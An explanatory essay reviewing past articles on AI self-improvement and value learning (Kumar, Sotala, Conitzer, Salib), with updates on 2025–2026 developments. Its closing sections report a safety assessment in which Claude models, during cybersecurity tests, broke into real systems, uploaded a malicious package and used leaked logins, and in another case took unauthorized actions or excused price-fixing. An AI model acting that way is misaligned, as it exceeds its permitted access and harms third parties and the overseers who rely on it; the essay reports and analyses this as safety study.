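### Can an AI judge its own reasoning?

Creighton writes that an AI system cannot use its own reasoning to "determine whether or not its reasoning is good." This claim is much stronger than Gödel's theorem, which concerns formal proofs of consistency. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* makes the more careful claim that an agent cannot *formally* trust its own reasoning.

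A system can discover that its reasoning is bad by deriving a contradiction or making predictions that fail. It can also gather evidence that its reasoning is good, for example by counting how many of 10,000 predictions made at 90% confidence came true. It can give a child agent problems with checkable answers and compare the scores. None of this is proof, and tests can miss rare failures, as they did with the neural network that completed 1,000 simulated drives without a crash, but people trust their own reasoning on similar grounds.

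Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would offer limited reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. A consistent system can also be wrong about the world if it starts from false assumptions.

Kumar told Creighton that logical inductors, developed at MIRI, might offer a satisfying form of self-referential reasoning. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that one based on ordinary arithmetic gives increasingly high probability to the claim that ever longer searches will find no contradiction in arithmetic. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because a high probability is not a proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors also trust their own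 future beliefs, which is close to what a parent needs in order to trust a child. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, so a parent can't use them to decide how far to trust a particular child today.

At the end of the article, Creighton mentions logical inductors as a possible solution to the problem, without noticing that they conflict with the earlier sentence.

### AI research by AI in 2026

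Recursive self-improvement is now an open research goal. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference, was due to host the first formal workshop on it in April 2026, and the organizers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine Foom that the work was "unconscionable." Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organizers, replied that self-improvement was at an early stage and that research on its safety would be welcome.

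The evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

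The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true, since AI may be contributing a lot just to keep progress steady if each advance takes more work than the last. But the October report is better evidence about speed because it rests on measurements, which do not show the rapid takeoff that Creighton described.

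AI now writes some of the code that people had to supply in 2019, so this already goes beyond the training that Kumar contrasted with self-improvement. But it isn't true self-improvement in Kumar's sense as long as people direct most of the work.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

A capable AI might also choose not to improve itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI considering whether to create a more capable successor would face the same danger people face from advanced AI. The successor might have different goals and be better at achieving them. Salib, a law professor, uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

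Copying the parent's goal might not help. If an AI aims to maximize the paper clips it makes itself, a copy with the same aim will compete with it for metal. Sharing a single reward function may fail too, because systems can learn goals that differ from what their training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. A parent that has learned different goals from the ones its training rewarded cannot simply copy them into a child, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

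Salib expects AI systems to understand this risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to make a successor share their goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way."

That condition makes the prediction hard to test. DeepMind's models help build their successors, but people direct the work, and Salib acknowledges that people might push AI past human level themselves. The models may also lack stable goals they would act to protect. So their cooperation is only weak evidence against the argument, though it shows none of the reluctance Salib expected.

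Salib's obstacle does not depend on Gödel's or Löb's theorem, and solving Kumar's problem would not remove it. Kumar's problem is whether the parent should believe its child's proofs. The parent already knows what the child is trying to do, because the child acts only on proofs that its actions are safe. In Salib's case, the parent might trust its child's reasoning completely and still have good reason to worry about what the child will use it for.

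## Kaj Sotala on how AI systems could learn human values

Kumar mostly set aside the question of which outcomes an AI system should bring about. For the last of the eight articles, from August 2019, Creighton interviewed Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, about one part of that question, how a system could find out what people value.

### Three kinds of agent

The article sorts agents by how they make decisions. A reflex agent follows a fixed rule, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating below a set temperature. A goal-based agent looks for actions that reach a goal, such as buying everything on a shopping list. If it can't buy everything, it has no way to decide what to give up. A utility-based agent can decide because it has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it chooses the option with the highest expected total.

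In Creighton's example, a shopper needs milk more than shoes, but both stores are about to close and the shoe store is nearer. Creighton gives no numbers, but suppose the milk is worth 10 and the shoes 6, and the shopper has a 40% chance of reaching the grocery store in time and a 90% chance of reaching the shoe store. The expected values are 4 for the milk and 5.4 for the shoes, so the shopper goes for the shoes. Creighton then mistakenly attributes this way of choosing to goal-based agents.

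### The toll road and the heart attack

Sotala's main example is a choice of route. Person A would pay a $5 toll to save five minutes but not $10, so they value a minute at between $1 and $2. Person B takes the shortest route at any price. Even one person's preferences can shift. Someone who always takes the slow, cheap road will want the fast one if they are on the way to the hospital with a heart attack.

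Creighton reports Sotala's view that current utility-based agents assume fixed priorities and therefore can't cope with such shifts. This is true of a system that stores a single price per minute, but not of utility functions in general. A function can take the whole situation into account:

utility = −(toll in dollars) − w × (minutes of travel),

where w is 1.5 on an ordinary day and 1,000 during a heart attack. Saving five minutes is normally worth $7.50, so Person A refuses the $10 toll. During a heart attack it is worth $5,000, so Person A pays. The function stays the same throughout.

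Learning the function is the hard part. Five hundred ordinary commutes might determine the 1.5, but they are equally consistent with any value of w during a heart attack. The system could keep several candidate functions and average them. If it gives equal weight to 1.5 and 1,000, five minutes are worth about $2,500 and it takes the toll road, but only because someone thought to include the 1,000. In *Desiderata for a model of human values*, Sotala (2015) considers a proposal of this type a reasonable start, but objects that it provides no way to judge whether a utility function is correct.

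Sotala's stronger objection is that utility functions "describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior." A system with a model of why the driver cares about travel time could work out what to do in a heart attack without having observed one. A utility function could also include survival, but a system that observes only commutes would have no basis for including it.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), the paper behind the interview, gives a clearer example. In a psychological test, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. A model based only on their choices would imply that they prefer two treats to five.

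Knowing why people value something also helps when the world changes. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, so flying over private land would have been trespassing. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew only that landowners wanted unlimited control would have banned planes, without seeing that flights barely interfered with what landowners wanted that control for.

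### Concepts learned from text

Sotala thought AI systems might discover some of this structure by themselves. His early example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that a program adjusts while it learns a language task. In this case the task was to tell valid sentences from invalid ones. Nobody taught the program about gender, but it developed a consistent difference between male and female words. Simplified to two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, "king" might be (1, 1), "man" (0, 1) and "woman" (0, −1). Then

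king − man + woman = (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1),

which is the position of "queen." Real embeddings use many more numbers, and the result only lands near the right word.

The other example is GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned to continue a piece of text. Given a homework assignment about the American Civil War, it wrote something like a high school essay. Given a sentence about Legolas and Gimli, it added Aragorn and Rivendell. Sotala argues that neither system was designed to learn as a human would, yet both developed representations similar to human ones.

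According to Revathi Kumar, Sotala's FLI project was to research whether AI systems could learn concepts the way humans do. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues later argued that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. But a system can understand what people mean by "freedom" without knowing how much they would give up for it.

Sotala illustrates the danger with a machine that learns that people want to be happy and connects their brains to computers that stimulate constant joy. Creighton attributes this to an inaccurate model that leaves out how happiness competes with values such as freedom. Better knowledge of human values would correct that error, but it wouldn't stop a machine that could already predict people's objections and went ahead because its goal was to maximize happiness.

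### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies rewards and the system learns the behavior that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from observed behavior, the rewards that would explain it. Working out Person A's price per minute from two choices is a very small example.

Creighton mentions the method but doesn't explain it or its main weakness, which is that people make mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, a summary of Owain Evans's grant, notes that such algorithms assume people plan optimally, although people often plan routes worse than Google Maps does. If someone takes a 30-minute road because they haven't heard of a free 25-minute one, the algorithm may infer that they dislike the faster road. Even if people behaved perfectly, their behavior wouldn't be enough to identify their values, because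 it would also fit the useless explanation that every outcome has a reward of zero, which makes any behavior optimal.

Sotala writes that none of the existing proposals had a satisfactory definition of human values. The closest was in a 2015 paper by Sezener, which treats a person as maximizing a sum of rewards and searches all possible programs for the one that produces those rewards, favoring simpler programs. Sotala doubts that simplicity alone would lead the search to plausible values. A single reward function also seems unable to represent inner conflict, such as that of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it.

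### Values as expected reward

Sotala's own definition relies on a distinction between reward, which an agent receives at a particular moment, and value, which is the reward it can expect from a situation onward. For a situation s,

V(s) = the expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a meal at a favorite café gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. Sitting at the table just before the meal has a value of 10, and standing outside, one step earlier, has a value of 9. Riding the bus there, a step before that, gives no reward itself but has a value of 8.1 because it leads to the meal.

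Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that people come to value these for their own sake. The brain may store at least part of its value function as affect, the good or bad feeling that a concept carries.

Some evidence suggests that feelings behave this way. People who are afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when someone might invite them. The fear spreads backward to earlier situations, like the value of the meal. Feelings also depend on context. Rats usually dislike intensely salty tastes, but they like them when their bodies are short of salt. These examples make a link between feelings and expected reward plausible, but they don't show that everything people value comes from past rewards.

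Creighton's summary of the definition is hard to reconcile with the paper. It describes values as variables considered "separately and independently" across situations, whereas Sotala's concepts join situations. It also omits affect, which is central to the paper. Parts of the explanation that Creighton attributes to Sotala closely follow the wording of MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a summary on the institute's website. Creighton credits MIRI, where Sotala was a research associate, only for a later quotation.

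### Sotala's design and its gaps

An AI system based on the definition would first learn what a person finds rewarding. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It could also estimate how much reward the person would get from living in an unfamiliar scenario, and how the person would then come to value it.

That last step seems to favor the happiness machine, since constant joy would score very high. Sotala answers this in his paper, but the article leaves his answer out. The system must judge its own actions by the person's existing values, so it may not rewrite their brain if they would not approve.

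This offers less protection against gradual change. Sotala notes that the order in which people consider moral dilemmas may affect their conclusions, because an intuition they override in one dilemma may carry less weight in the next. A system that chose the order could lead someone, through steps they approved one at a time, to values they would have rejected at the start. Sotala treats the flexibility of people's values mainly as an opportunity. He suggests that AI systems could together steer the world's population toward the values people could most widely agree on.

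In the paper, Sotala acknowledges other weaknesses in the framework. It isn't specific enough to make new predictions, and it would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to make more "utilitarian" judgments in moral dilemmas. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, a failing he finds in utility functions too. Creighton reports that by 2019 Sotala was working on a different approach that treats a person as a system of several agents.

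### Agreement instead of a correct answer

Sotala told Creighton that he doubts there is "any true fact of which values are correct." He would instead look for a way to combine values that as many people as possible could accept.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion with a better argument. Even if researchers became confident that one moral theory was true, many people would still disagree with it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept. These might come from beliefs that different cultures already share, such as support for human rights, or from voting and public deliberation. They might also come from asking what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. This argument doesn't require doubt about moral truth, but the principles people agree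 on could still be wrong.

### Vincent Conitzer and moral judgments

An earlier article, *The Evolution of AI* (2016), treats this risk as more serious. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reprinted it from Futurism. It is about Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University with a $200,000 FLI grant. The article appeared while Creighton edited Futurism, but its author is unknown because FLI credits it only to "a guest blogger."

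Conitzer's team asked people to make moral judgments and used machine learning to find the pattern in those judgments. This avoids one problem with inferring values from behavior, because people who break a promise can still say that breaking it was wrong.

Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, propose describing each dilemma by its morally relevant features. For a kidney transplant, these include how urgently a patient needs the organ and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. They also discuss the trust game, in which one player gives up, say, $50, the experimenter triples it, and a second player decides how much of the $150 to return. Many people think returning nothing is wrong, because the first player chose to trust the second. A rule based only on how much money each player ends up with would not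 account for this.

Early results were modest. Revathi Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* that the best program predicted people's moral ratings on a five-point scale 55% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. A fairer comparison would be with a program that always guesses the most common rating, which could score well above 20%.

In 2017 the team thought AI could not yet work from dilemmas described in ordinary language. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a system that did so. According to slides from the National Academies, human raters judged 92% of its answers acceptable.

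An AI system that agrees closely with today's raters could still copy their prejudices. Conitzer told Futurism that judgments collected a century earlier would have been much more racist and sexist, and that people a century from now might be appalled by how we treat animals.

Conitzer and colleagues hope that combining many people's views will cancel out individual mistakes. This works if the mistakes are independent. If 101 people each have a 70% chance of judging a case correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 30%, the majority will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The team also hopes that machine learning will reveal general principles that people hadn't noticed. That could counter a shared prejudice better, because people could see that a judgment conflicts with a principle they apply elsewhere.

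Sotala's model is meant to follow people's values as they change, so it would be less likely to preserve the prejudices of one period. It still could not determine whether a change was an improvement.

### Value learning in 2025 and 2026

Developers now train AI models largely with human feedback and written principles. In the first method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the answers they prefer more highly. A common formula is

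probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The main model then practices writing answers that score well. In the second method, an AI model does much of the judging, guided by a document that might tell it to prefer honest and harmless answers. Developers can revise such a document without collecting all the human judgments again, but they still have to decide whose principles go into it.

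Neither method requires the kind of definition Sotala thought was missing. Today's chatbots can advise a driver having a heart attack to ignore the toll because they have learned from text what heart attacks are and why they need urgent treatment. On this point, the GPT-2 example was a better indication of how AI would develop than Sotala's definition.

A happiness machine that can predict people's objections but acts anyway is now the more pressing concern, because a model can describe human values well and still act against them. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 alignment assessment that its model Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical.

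The assessment mainly covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database.

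The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. But when researchers showed separate copies of it the same evidence piece by piece, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Clearer evidence also led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but its behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

These conditions were unusual because the testers had asked for an attack, turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards and not specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. But a configuration mistake can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorized actions.

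Further training seems to help. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises reduced the tendency to interpret evidence in favor of continuing the task. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.
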